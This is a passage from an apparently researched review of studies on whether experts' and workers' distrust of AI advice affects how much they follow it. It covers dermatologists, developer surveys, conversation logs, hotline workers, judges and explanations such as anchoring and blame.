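The figures also show that a high rate of caught errors is little evidence of good judgement. When the AI contradicted them, the dermatologists switched to its answer in 14.4% of the cases where it was wrong and 10.0% of those where it was right, so they rejected correct advice at a higher rate than incorrect advice. Küper and colleagues, however, report slightly stronger reliance on correct than on incorrect advice, so their general measure of reliance presumably covers more than these switches.

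Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general reported more trust in this system, and those who reported more trust relied on it more. The indirect effect, the product of these two links, was 0.024 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.042). Medical experience had a negative indirect effect through trust, so more experienced dermatologists trusted the system less and relied on it less. Both results support the view that experts' attitudes affect how much they rely on AI, but neither shows how many wrong classifications distrustful dermatologists accepted.

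### Trust reported just before a decision

Trust in a system can also change from one decision to the next, and a single questionnaire misses these changes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to report their trust in a simulated AI after every decision, then looked at how those people used its next piece of advice. The participants were 20 doctors, who diagnosed invented patients from lists of symptoms, and 60 lay people, who answered school science questions. Everyone worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, answered again, learned who had been right, and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

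The AI was about as accurate (71%) as the doctors were without help (74%). In cases where the AI contradicted a doctor's first answer, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But when their trust was very low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses and so kept their own wrong ones, compared with 40% at other times.

The doctors accepted some of the AI's errors even when their trust was lower, and they still rejected about three in four errors when it was high. The comparison is based on fewer than 180 wrong diagnoses, since there were 20 doctors and the AI was wrong in 29% of cases. Some of these diagnoses did not contradict the doctor's first answer.

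Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching to the AI's answer across the three settings they tested, much higher than the 0.2 in the worked example. These correlations describe averages rather than individuals, because the researchers pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the latest trust rating, and calculated how often people switched at each rating. They then correlated the ratings with these averages, giving more weight to ratings with more decisions.

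Averaging makes a correlation look stronger because it removes most of the differences between people. Averaging the 1,000 reviewers in the same way would give just two points, 40% for those who distrust AI and 60% for those who trust it. A line passes exactly through any two points, so the correlation would be 1, although trust accounts for only 4% of the variation among individuals. The figures from 0.80 to 0.95 show that switching rises fairly steadily with trust, but a doctor's trust rating may still be a poor predictor of her next decision.

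Pooling also mixes comparisons between different doctors with comparisons between the same doctor's more and less trusting moments. Most of a generally distrustful doctor's decisions fall under the low ratings. A weak diagnostician might trust the AI more throughout and switch more often because she has good reason to doubt herself. Separating the two comparisons would require looking at how each doctor's behaviour changed as her own trust rose and fell.

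Participants also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, so their ratings reflected its record. People who had just seen it help them had some reason to follow it next time. Distrust based on that record is a judgement about one system, and a professional who has never used the system can't yet have this kind of distrust.

### Crowdworkers who check the evidence

Two larger studies used crowdworkers instead of experts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. An AI had judged each claim true or false, and four of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents of evidence for each claim. They then chose either to use the AI's verdict or "do more research". They used the verdict in 73% of cases when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

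Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after the task, and those who trusted the AI more had used more of its verdicts (r = 0.425). This is a substantial correlation by the standards of attitude research. Trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people used the AI. The correlation covers right and wrong verdicts together, so it doesn't show whether the less trusting participants caught more errors or simply used the AI less.

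Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups, each shown a different kind of explanation for the AI's verdicts. They report negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in all three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Taken at face value, this puzzling result means that people who trusted the AI more followed it less.

A correlation can be positive overall and negative within each group only if the groups differ greatly, with the more trusting groups also using the AI much more. Sun (2026), a co-author, reprints the study in her doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and gives average trust scores between 32.0 and 33.9 for the groups, on a scale from 10 to 50. The groups used the AI's verdicts in 52% to 58% of cases. These averages are so close that the positive and negative correlations can't all be right.

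The most likely explanation is a mistake. Perhaps Warren and colleagues printed the correlations for use of the *evidence* where those for agreement belonged. Weighted by group size, the three negative correlations average −0.29, which is exactly the correlation they report between trust and use of the evidence. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't comment on the change of sign and the thesis repeats the same numbers. But the overall correlation, which is positive, agrees with the paper's regression and written conclusion, so it seems safer to rely on that.

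It is less clear what the questionnaire measured. Some items ask whether the AI is competent or honest, but others ask whether the participant would feel comfortable acting on its information or would hesitate to use it. Sun's thesis renames the scale "subjective reliance". Part of the correlation is therefore between what people had just done and what they said they would do, which is closer to intention than to trust. Participants also answered the questionnaire at the end, so their choices may have influenced their ratings.

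Participants with less trust more often said that they had based their decision on the documents, which suggests one way distrust could help. In Sun's further analysis, participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they reported using the evidence and in 64% of the others. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But another described losing trust because the AI's decision contradicted the evidence. In that case the checking came before the distrust, and a questionnaire at the end can't show which order was more common.

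Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Bias in the Loop* by asking about attitudes a week before the task. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States, who first answered six questions about AI and automation. The later invitation presented the task as unrelated to the survey. Participants checked ten greenhouse gas emission values that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers controlled these values and randomly made the first three either all right or all wrong.

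Participants who were sceptical of AI spotted errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. This is the clearest evidence in favour of distrust, because the attitude preceded the behaviour and accuracy counts both accepting wrong values and changing correct ones. The extra errors the sceptics caught must therefore have outweighed any correct values they changed.

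This result may not hold with a more accurate AI. Some participants saw at least three wrong suggestions in ten, and distrust is more useful when an AI is wrong more often. If the AI erred only once in a hundred cases, the same sceptics would have few errors to catch and many chances to change a correct value.

Beck and colleagues describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. But the strongest predictor can still be weak if age, sex and education predict very little. As with the doctors, the sceptics may also have differed from the others in more than their opinion of AI. For example, people who are careful by habit might be both warier of new technology and better at reading tables.

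The correct emissions figure was in the report, and finding it took patience more than training. A radiologist can't look up the answer. Scepticism may help most when the advice is easy to check, and less when a person who doubts it can only rely on her own uncertain judgement.

### AI in general and the advice at hand

These studies asked about quite different things. The table sets them beside three experiments with doctors that also compared attitudes with behaviour:

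| Who took part | Experts? | What they gave their opinion of | Did a lower opinion go with following the AI less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 dermatologists | Yes | Technology in general, and this system | Yes |
| 20 doctors diagnosing invented patients | Yes | This system, after every decision | Yes, for right and wrong advice |
| 265 doctors reading chest X-rays (2021) | Yes | AI | Not detected for accepting both wrong diagnoses |
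| 223 doctors treating an invented disease, in two experiments | Yes | AI in general, and this system's reliability | Not clearly |
| 208 crowdworkers checking claims | No | This system, after the task | Yes |
| 2,784 crowdworkers checking emissions figures | No | AI and automation in general, a week earlier | Yes, and they were more accurate |

People's opinion of a particular system should predict their behaviour better than their opinion of AI as a whole. A physician may object to AI in medicine and still use one tool that has worked well for her. The West Point cadets doubted AI in general, yet they adjusted to how thoroughly the algorithm they were using had been tested. The Greek teachers' ratings also concerned AI grading as a practice, not the suggested grade of 5. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict whether they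 relied on an AI. Küper and colleagues' results may help explain this, because in their data the general tendency affected reliance through trust in the specific system, and such indirect effects are usually weak.

The table only partly fits this expectation. Beck and colleagues found a link with a general attitude measured a week earlier, but researchers found no clear link when doctors treating an invented disease rated the system they were using. Small samples could explain much of this. A study needs nearly 200 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The experiments with the invented disease had 105 and 118 doctors, and the X-ray experiment analysed its 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians separately. Each of these analyses could easily have missed a link as strong as the one in the worked example, so a failure to detect one is weak evidence that experts'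 attitudes don't matter.

Asking about the particular advice also has a drawback. Answers to questions closer to the decision predict it better but explain it less. If a researcher asked a radiologist whether she believed an AI's reading of a particular X-ray, her answer would match her diagnosis almost perfectly, because the two are practically the same judgment. She might reject the reading because she distrusts AI or because she can see in the image that it is wrong, and only a question asked before she saw the X-ray could help to tell these apart.

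## Surveys, interviews and records from real use

Outside experiments, it is hard to demonstrate a gap between experts' stated distrust of AI advice and their reliance on it. Researchers need to know a professional's opinion of an AI system, what she did with its advice, and whether the advice was right, and they seldom know all three.

### Developers who use AI tools they distrust

The best-known figures come from an annual survey of software developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the 2025 survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow (2025) also asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" Of the 33,662 people who answered, 78.5% used them at least occasionally and 47.1% daily.

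The two shares add up to 124.5%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 24.5% of them used AI tools whose accuracy they distrusted.

The newest survey has 30,903 responses, but fewer people answered each question. Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much they "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow:

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
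| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
| "Not sure / I do not use AI tools" | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that 87% have some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports "growing distrust in AI" from the same survey. Both trends are hard to establish because the answer options changed. A developer who tests everything because she doubts AI's accuracy would have counted as distrustful in 2025. In 2026 she would probably choose the answer in the third row, which Stack Overflow counts as trust. But under Lee and See's definition, trust matters when someone is uncertain and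 vulnerable, and a developer who accepts only what she has verified is avoiding both conditions. Without the third row, the share with some trust falls from 87% to 39%.

The 87% also seems to leave out developers who avoid AI altogether. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives the 2026 question about use as "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" Libnanews' *Developers* reports that 17,464 people answered and that 65.9% used coding assistants or agents. According to TechRadar, 17.2%, or about 3,000 people, used no AI tools. That leaves about 14,460 users, close to the 14,304 people who answered the question about trust, so apparently almost everyone who answered that question was a user. If so, nearly all of the 1,754 developers who do not trust AI for most work tasks use it for something, and they make up about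 one in eight users.

Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and e-mail list, so these volunteers may not resemble developers in general.

### Why using a distrusted tool is not over-reliance

Suppose a developer asks an AI tool for code that calculates when invoices are due. She doubts the result, tests it on a few dates, finds that it mishandles leap years and fixes the error. She has used a tool she distrusts but has not over-relied on it, because she did not accept its mistake. Her distrust may be why she ran the tests.

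A developer who checks AI-written date code may still rely on it too much, since she might test only dates on which it works. The radiologists in the wrong-advice experiments had the images in front of them and still accepted many errors. But answers to a survey about only trust and use can't show whether a developer caught a leap-year error in the code.

In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said they encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". This figure is often quoted as a sign of frustration, but it reflects only the errors that respondents noticed.

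In a smaller survey on learning, described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 58% of developers used AI along with technical documentation, and only 1% used AI alone. Lack of trust in the results was the most common barrier to learning with AI, even among daily users, 38% of whom named it, compared with 47% of weekly users. Distrust may lead people to use AI less often, or frequent use may reassure them.

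*AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. The survey covered more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it, that is, before saving it to the project's shared history. Therefore, at least 48% of the developers lacked full trust in the code but sometimes skipped the check.

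This comes closer to showing a gap between distrust and behaviour, but "not fully" trusting AI code and "not always" checking it are weak conditions. A sensible programmer does not fully trust her own code either, and she might check everything that handles payments but not a prototype she plans to throw away. Of the developers surveyed, 88% used AI for prototypes, but 58% used it for critical services, which is more worrying. Sonar also has a commercial interest in the finding that developers check too little.

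### Workers who do not check AI output

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Yet TechInformed reports that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

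These figures concern different groups, so they don't show that the same people distrust AI and follow it anyway. The first covers the public, including people who never use AI at work. The 66% can hardly cover all employees, because Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that only 58% of the more than 32,000 workers in the study intentionally used AI at work. If the 66% refers to those users, about 38% of all employees had relied on unchecked output (0.58 × 0.66). Even if just over half of employees were unwilling to trust AI, that 38% could all be among the rest.

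The national summaries give the survey item as "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy". This covers accepting a suggested title for a meeting as well as a figure for a client's tax return, and the output may have been correct. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), 57% of workers said they had relied on AI in this way, and 59% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The second answer is better evidence of over-reliance, although people can report only the mistakes they discover.

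The corresponding figures in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025) are 78% and 73%. Melbourne Business School describes Australian workers as the most mistrustful in the world and says that trust in AI is highest in emerging economies, which usually include China. In these two countries, more distrust goes with less unchecked reliance, as it does in most studies that compare individuals. But a comparison of two countries that differ in so many ways is weak evidence, and even in Australia more than half of workers had relied on unchecked output.

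### Students who trust teachers more but ask AI more

Interviews can show why people use a source they doubt. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science for 60 to 75 minutes each. The students thought aloud while comparing pairs of explanations about electrical circuits, one written by a person and one by an AI. At first the explanations had no labels. In later rounds they were labeled by source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped.

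The students said they trusted human experts more, because teaching assistants knew the subject and where students struggled, whereas AI made things up and was weak at mathematics. But the students said they turned to AI more often. They were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a teacher, or did not want to bother one. One said of AI, "I use it way more than I probably should." Another, who called it "terrible at math", said it was her only option when she was stuck at two in the morning.

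These reasons make the behaviour fairly easy to understand. Someone who needs help at 2 AM is choosing between AI and no help, so her higher opinion of the teaching assistant doesn't affect her choice. Label experiments can't detect this because they give everyone the advice, without anyone having to make an effort or risk embarrassment to get it.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are "systematically" separate, with trust depending on judgements of competence and reliance on social and practical convenience. Eight interviews can't establish this. They also measured reliance from the students' own accounts, and defined it as choosing whom to ask, so a student who relies on AI in this sense may still reject half its answers. Some explanations in the comparison task were deliberately wrong, so the task could have shown whether students accepted them, but the paper reports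 only themes and quotations, not how often students chose the wrong explanation.

The participants were students working outside their own field, so the study is weak evidence of how experts treat AI advice. Professionals might have similar motives. For example, a junior doctor may find it easier to ask a chatbot than to wake a consultant. But she would also have duties to a patient, and may have colleagues on the same shift whose job is to answer her questions.

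### How people question answers in real conversations

Conversation logs show what people do when no researcher is asking questions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message, taken from about 98,000 English-language conversations in two collections. One contains conversations that users shared publicly, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to make available for research.

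A language model labelled users' messages "checking" if they asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?"), "challenging" if they disputed the answer or offered a correction, and "accepting" if the user carried on without visibly doing either. About a quarter of the messages fitted none of these labels, for example because the AI had made no claim to check. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the remaining 368,644 messages.

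Users count as accepting an AI answer if they look it up elsewhere, find that it is right and continue the conversation, or if they already knew it was right. The 71% acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how often people accept what AI tells them without checking. The model that sorted the responses may also have missed some checks. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many checks it had put in another category.

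The analysis also includes only answers that someone replied to, so it misses people who distrusted an answer and left. However, people may be more likely to share a conversation publicly if they caught the AI in a mistake, which would raise the measured rate of checking and challenging. That rate was higher in the public collection (30.3%) than in the other (25.2%), although the collections also differ in their users and AI systems.

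Checking that appears in a log can also fail. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a court penalised American lawyers for submitting rulings that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a ruling was real, and it had answered yes. His question would count as checking in a log. In these logs, only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address, while 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority for support. Users who wanted evidence often had to ask the system that had made the claim or search for themselves.

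In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) than help with writing (5.2%), perhaps because code that fails to run exposes an error immediately.

Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. One doubtful answer may make people warier of the next, or questioning may be more common throughout some conversations. Biswas and Lin separated these explanations by comparing exchanges within the same conversation, which reduced the difference to between roughly −3 and +8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Most of the pattern therefore comes from differences between conversations, which could reflect the user, the task or the quality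 of the AI system. The logs contain no measure of users' trust, which would help to distinguish these causes.

Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers were right, so we can't tell from the logs whether people relied too much on the system or used a good system efficiently. Most users are anonymous, so nobody can tell which of them are experts on the subject they ask about.

### Professionals who override recommendations

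Case files from public agencies can fill some of these gaps, because they show decisions by people whose profession is known. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect calls for an investigation. Software shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records.

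A technical fault fed the software wrong information about some families, so it showed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been, which let them study responses to wrong advice in real use, much as an experiment would. The workers were less likely to follow a score when the fault had distorted it, even when overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the software, so they were not simply ignoring it.

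A "correct" score here is the one the software would have shown without the fault, which may still have been a poor estimate of the danger to a child. The study is therefore stronger evidence that workers can detect faulty scores than that their overrides protected children. The records also don't include workers' opinions of the software, so they can't show whether distrust helped.

Frequent overriding can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended a decision based on the risk of misconduct, and judges often overrode it. When they did, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% were more accurate, seemingly because they made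 more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

Most of these judges relied too little on the algorithm, like the dermatologists who rejected nearly all of an AI's useful corrections. A judge may have legitimate aims other than preventing misconduct, but overrides no better than random are poor evidence that the judge is good at catching an algorithm's errors.

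In hospital trials by Walker and colleagues (2023) and Taylor and colleagues (2025), clinicians also reportedly rejected AI advice that conflicted with their own judgement. As with the judges, this does not show that the advice was wrong.

### Why people may override more in the field

Professionals at work usually have information that the software lacks. A hotline worker hears the caller's account and can look up the family's history, so she still has much of her own evidence when the software's data is faulty. In most of the X-ray and mammogram experiments, the radiologist had little information except the image that the AI had supposedly read, so she had no independent way to resolve an ambiguous image. The hotline workers' access to other evidence is probably the best explanation for the hotline result, since the fault made the score conflict directly with what they could find out for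 themselves.

Repeated use also lets people learn what a normal recommendation looks like. A worker who has seen hundreds of scores may notice when a family with a long history of reports gets a strangely low score. Most experiments end after a few dozen cases, and participants often aren't told which recommendations were wrong. Feedback in real use is incomplete too. A judge may learn that a released defendant committed a crime, but never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Judges could therefore learn to override recommendations for release too often, because they see little evidence of when they were wrong to detain someone.

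The hotline workers also had more responsibility than the teachers in Greece. A worker who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger, whereas the teachers were marking the work of a fictional student. Greater responsibility could make people check more carefully. It could also make them rely more on their own judgement without improving it, or follow the software because an override requires an explanation. The hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the software, which should have discouraged them from doing so and makes their overrides more striking.

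Finally, field studies do not cover a random sample of tools, cases or people. An agency may have stopped using a tool after staff followed its advice with obviously disastrous results, and researchers can study only agencies that keep good records and share them. In experiments, researchers often choose the tool's errors in advance and may pick ones they expect people to miss.

Much of the deference that experiments are designed to detect is also missing from the records. Suppose a worker would disagree with the software in 30 out of 100 cases if she judged them alone. She overrides it in 20 of these and gives way in the other 10, so her file shows 20 overrides and 80 agreements. Her file doesn't distinguish the 10 cases in which the software changed her mind from the 70 in which she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

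## Why distrust might not protect

During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system wrongly fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. They had good reason to distrust the system, but case files can show only that an expert deferred to a machine, not why. Several things could have kept distrust from preventing the error. The classification may have influenced how the operators interpreted everything else, they may have had no time to check it, or they may have worried more about failing to fire than about firing by mistake.

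### A number can pull on people who reject it

If AI advice influences experts through anchoring, their distrust hardly matters. In anchoring, merely seeing a number affects a person's judgement, and this should happen whether or not she believes the source.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a number presented as random would influence legal professionals' sentencing. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the case they used, in which a woman had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, read that the prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and were told that this number was random. They judged whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then gave their own sentence. In another experiment, junior lawyers threw dice to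 set the demand themselves, but the researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine. Both groups gave longer sentences after the higher number.

Most of the junior lawyers (79%) said that the dice number was irrelevant to their decision. The other 21% are unlikely to have produced the whole effect. The average sentences after high and low throws differed by 0.8 standard deviations. If only the 21% had responded to the dice, their average sentences would have had to differ by nearly four standard deviations. So at least some of the lawyers who called the number irrelevant must have shifted their sentences towards it.

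These experiments were small, with 39 and 52 participants, and the result for the experienced judges and prosecutors only just reached statistical significance. The evidence for anchoring in legal judgements generally is stronger. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. In studies that compared a high number with a low one, the average difference was 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. For irrelevant numbers, the uncorrected average was 0.72. Professionals showed slightly smaller effects than lay people, but the gap could be due to chance. The combined results include the dice experiment, so they are not an independent repetition of it.

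Distrust works somewhat like a warning, and warnings don't seem to help much. Englich cites a 1996 experiment in which forewarning people did not reduce anchoring. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a later study that found evidence against warnings changing how far people adjust. But that study used starting numbers people had come up with themselves, so it is weaker evidence about numbers that come from someone else.

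The judges also had to compare the random number with the right sentence before they answered. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that anchoring can disappear without this step, as it did in an experiment where a heckler shouted what the sentence should be into the courtroom. When they gave 475 law students a manslaughter case without asking for this comparison, the demands of both prosecution and defence still influenced the sentence. But a prosecutor's demand carries information about the case, so considering it may be reasonable. Approving or correcting an AI's mark probably resembles the experiments with the comparison, because a teacher who decides whether to keep a mark of 5 has to ask whether 5 is too low.

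An AI's suggestion usually carries information, so moving towards it is not in itself evidence of anchoring. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, compares such starting points to the price of a neighbouring house. Someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from what the three-bedroom one next door sold for, as long as she adjusts enough for the extra room. To isolate anchoring, a researcher needs a number that everyone knows to be worthless.

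Anchoring predicts that neither the AI label nor a person's opinion of AI will matter. This fits the X-ray experiment, in which doctors accepted about as many wrong diagnoses from Dr. Johnson as from CHEST-AI. It does not fit the Danish physicians, a third of whom barely changed their estimates after seeing an AI result, or the studies in which distrustful people followed AI less. Anchoring may be weaker when people have already written down an answer, as those physicians had, because their own number is then a competing starting point. Anchoring could explain why even sceptics leave part of an AI error uncorrected, but not why some people leave more of it uncorrected than others.

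### Objecting to AI without doubting its answer

Even sincere distrust may not give people a reason to look for mistakes. Most of the reservations the Greek teachers wrote down were about what an AI cannot know of a child's life, not whether it can add up marks. People can also think poorly of AI's ethics but highly of its abilities. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants, before using an automated aid, expected it to do much better than a human aid.

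If this explanation is right, experts' ratings of AI's accuracy should predict whether they follow its advice, but their ratings of its ethical acceptability should not. Experts should also act on their distrust only in cases where their particular doubt applies. For example, a teacher who thinks AI misses context should overrule it when a student has been ill and accept its marks otherwise.

The data that Goulas and colleagues deposited could provide a first test of this explanation, because the teachers rated fairness and ethical acceptability separately, though only after they had marked. One result already suggests that the explanation doesn't fully account for the teachers' behaviour. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague, but corrected less of the error when the AI marked too harshly than when a colleague did. The explanation also doesn't cover people who doubt a tool's accuracy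 and use it anyway, as the Patriot operators did.

### The effort of checking

Distrust may make experts want to check an AI's advice without giving them the time or energy to do it. Suppose one doctor thinks the AI is wrong once in 20 cases and another thinks it is wrong once in 10. Each gets 60 recommendations in a shift and has ten minutes for checking, and each check takes five minutes. Both can check only two recommendations, so they will catch almost the same number of errors, even though the second doctor expects twice as many.

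Researchers long associated automation bias with people who handle several tasks at once, such as pilots. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, argued that the bias depends on how hard the machine's output is to verify. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the review also found automation bias in single tasks, such as interpreting a heart trace or looking for cancer in an image.

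In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice. The researchers attributed the commission errors partly to students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. In a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues, 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25% with a traditional one, presumably because a traditional checklist makes pilots look at more of the instruments themselves.

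If effort is the obstacle, attitudes should matter most when checking is easy. Jovchevski and colleagues describe studies by Skitka and colleagues that found roughly this pattern. When all the relevant data were easy to get, people who believed in the superiority of computers were much more likely to follow a recommendation that the data contradicted. In a later study the link was weak, and the researchers concluded that beliefs matter less than vigilance and effort once information is harder to obtain. The studies also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the result that sceptical crowdworkers caught more errors when they could look up the correct emissions figure.

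The effort of checking does not easily explain the Greek teachers' marks. They could find the fair mark by counting items on a checklist, yet their final marks were still well below it on average. Perhaps people will not even count to four items for an unpaid survey. If that is not the reason, something other than the effort of checking kept their marks low.

### Who takes the blame

An expert may check the advice, conclude that it is probably wrong and follow it anyway, because she would bear more blame for a mistake of her own than for one she shared with the machine. Suppose a radiologist has to choose between the AI's answer and its opposite, and cares only about blame. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong. If she follows it, she risks the blame for agreeing with a wrong machine. If she overrides it, she risks the blame for rejecting a right one. Overriding is safer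 for her only if:

*p* > blame for a wrong override / (blame for a wrong override + blame for wrongly following)

If a radiologist would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the AI and for wrongly following it, she should override whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the AI is wrong. She will then follow the AI even when she is 70% sure it is wrong, and being more sceptical protects the patient only if it raises her certainty above 75%.

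There is some evidence that experts in real institutions face professional pressure to use or follow AI tools. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. They also describe an American system, NarxCare, that can flag doctors who prescribe against its recommendations as "overprescribers", with possible consequences for their licence. The survey comes closer than most evidence to showing distrust and use in the same people, but it doesn't show whether they accepted the tools' errors. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, keeping the AI's result on file made at most a small difference, but those radiologists faced no real lawsuit.

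In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023) asked 806 people to choose between a human and an algorithm for medical or financial advice. Participants saw the human adviser as more responsible for the outcome, which made them more likely to choose the human. This suggests that someone who wants to share the blame would prefer a colleague, because an algorithm cannot be held to account. However, the experiment did not test whether people would overrule an algorithm their employer had already installed. People who want to share blame could avoid consulting an AI but still hesitate to contradict it for fear of being solely responsible.

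Neither motive can explain much in the Greek experiment, because nobody could have blamed the teachers for a fictional student's mark.

### Pressure from an adviser who can take offence

Lowering trust in an adviser can even make people more compliant. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which an adviser had a personal interest in what the other person chose. When the adviser disclosed this conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, and more of them did. Refusing became awkward because it might look like an accusation of bias and would deny the adviser a benefit that both now knew about. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

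The experiments establish that trust and compliance can move in opposite directions, and they do so with random assignment, which the correlational studies lack. Whether the result carries over to a machine depends on the mechanism. An AI system has no commission to lose and takes no offence, and people often consult it alone. All of this should make its advice *easier* to reject than a person's. The students interviewed by Pal and colleagues gave a related reason for turning to AI, which was that it spared them embarrassment in front of a teacher. If the main force were social pressure, the Greek teachers should have found a colleague's harsh mark harder to overrule, and they did the opposite. (The colleague was only a label, so there was little pressure to begin with.)

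Experts who distrust AI advice could still feel pressure from the people around them to follow it. If a hospital's head of radiology chose the system and praised it to the board, a junior doctor who keeps overriding it is also contradicting her boss. A chatbot that apologises and speaks in the first person might bring back some of the awkwardness of rejecting a person's advice, too. The disclosure experiments suggest testing both possibilities by checking whether people who distrust the advice follow it less when nobody will learn what they decided.

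### What a general opinion can predict

Part of the gap between distrust and behaviour may come from how researchers measure distrust. In *Attitude-behavior relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if they correspond in action, target, context and time. An opinion of AI grading in general hardly matches the act of keeping a single AI-suggested grade of 5, so the link between them should be weak. It should be just as weak between general opinions about exercise or religion and specific acts.

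A general attitude should predict a person's average over many decisions better than it predicts any one of them. If an attitude has a correlation of *r* with each single decision, and the decisions have a correlation of *c* with one another, then its correlation with the average of *n* decisions is:

*r* / √((1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*) / *n*)

With *r* and *c* both at 0.1, the correlation rises from 0.1 for one decision to about 0.26 for the average of 20. An experiment that gives each teacher only one suggested mark, as the Greek one did, could therefore make distrust look nearly useless even if it would noticeably affect a term's marking.

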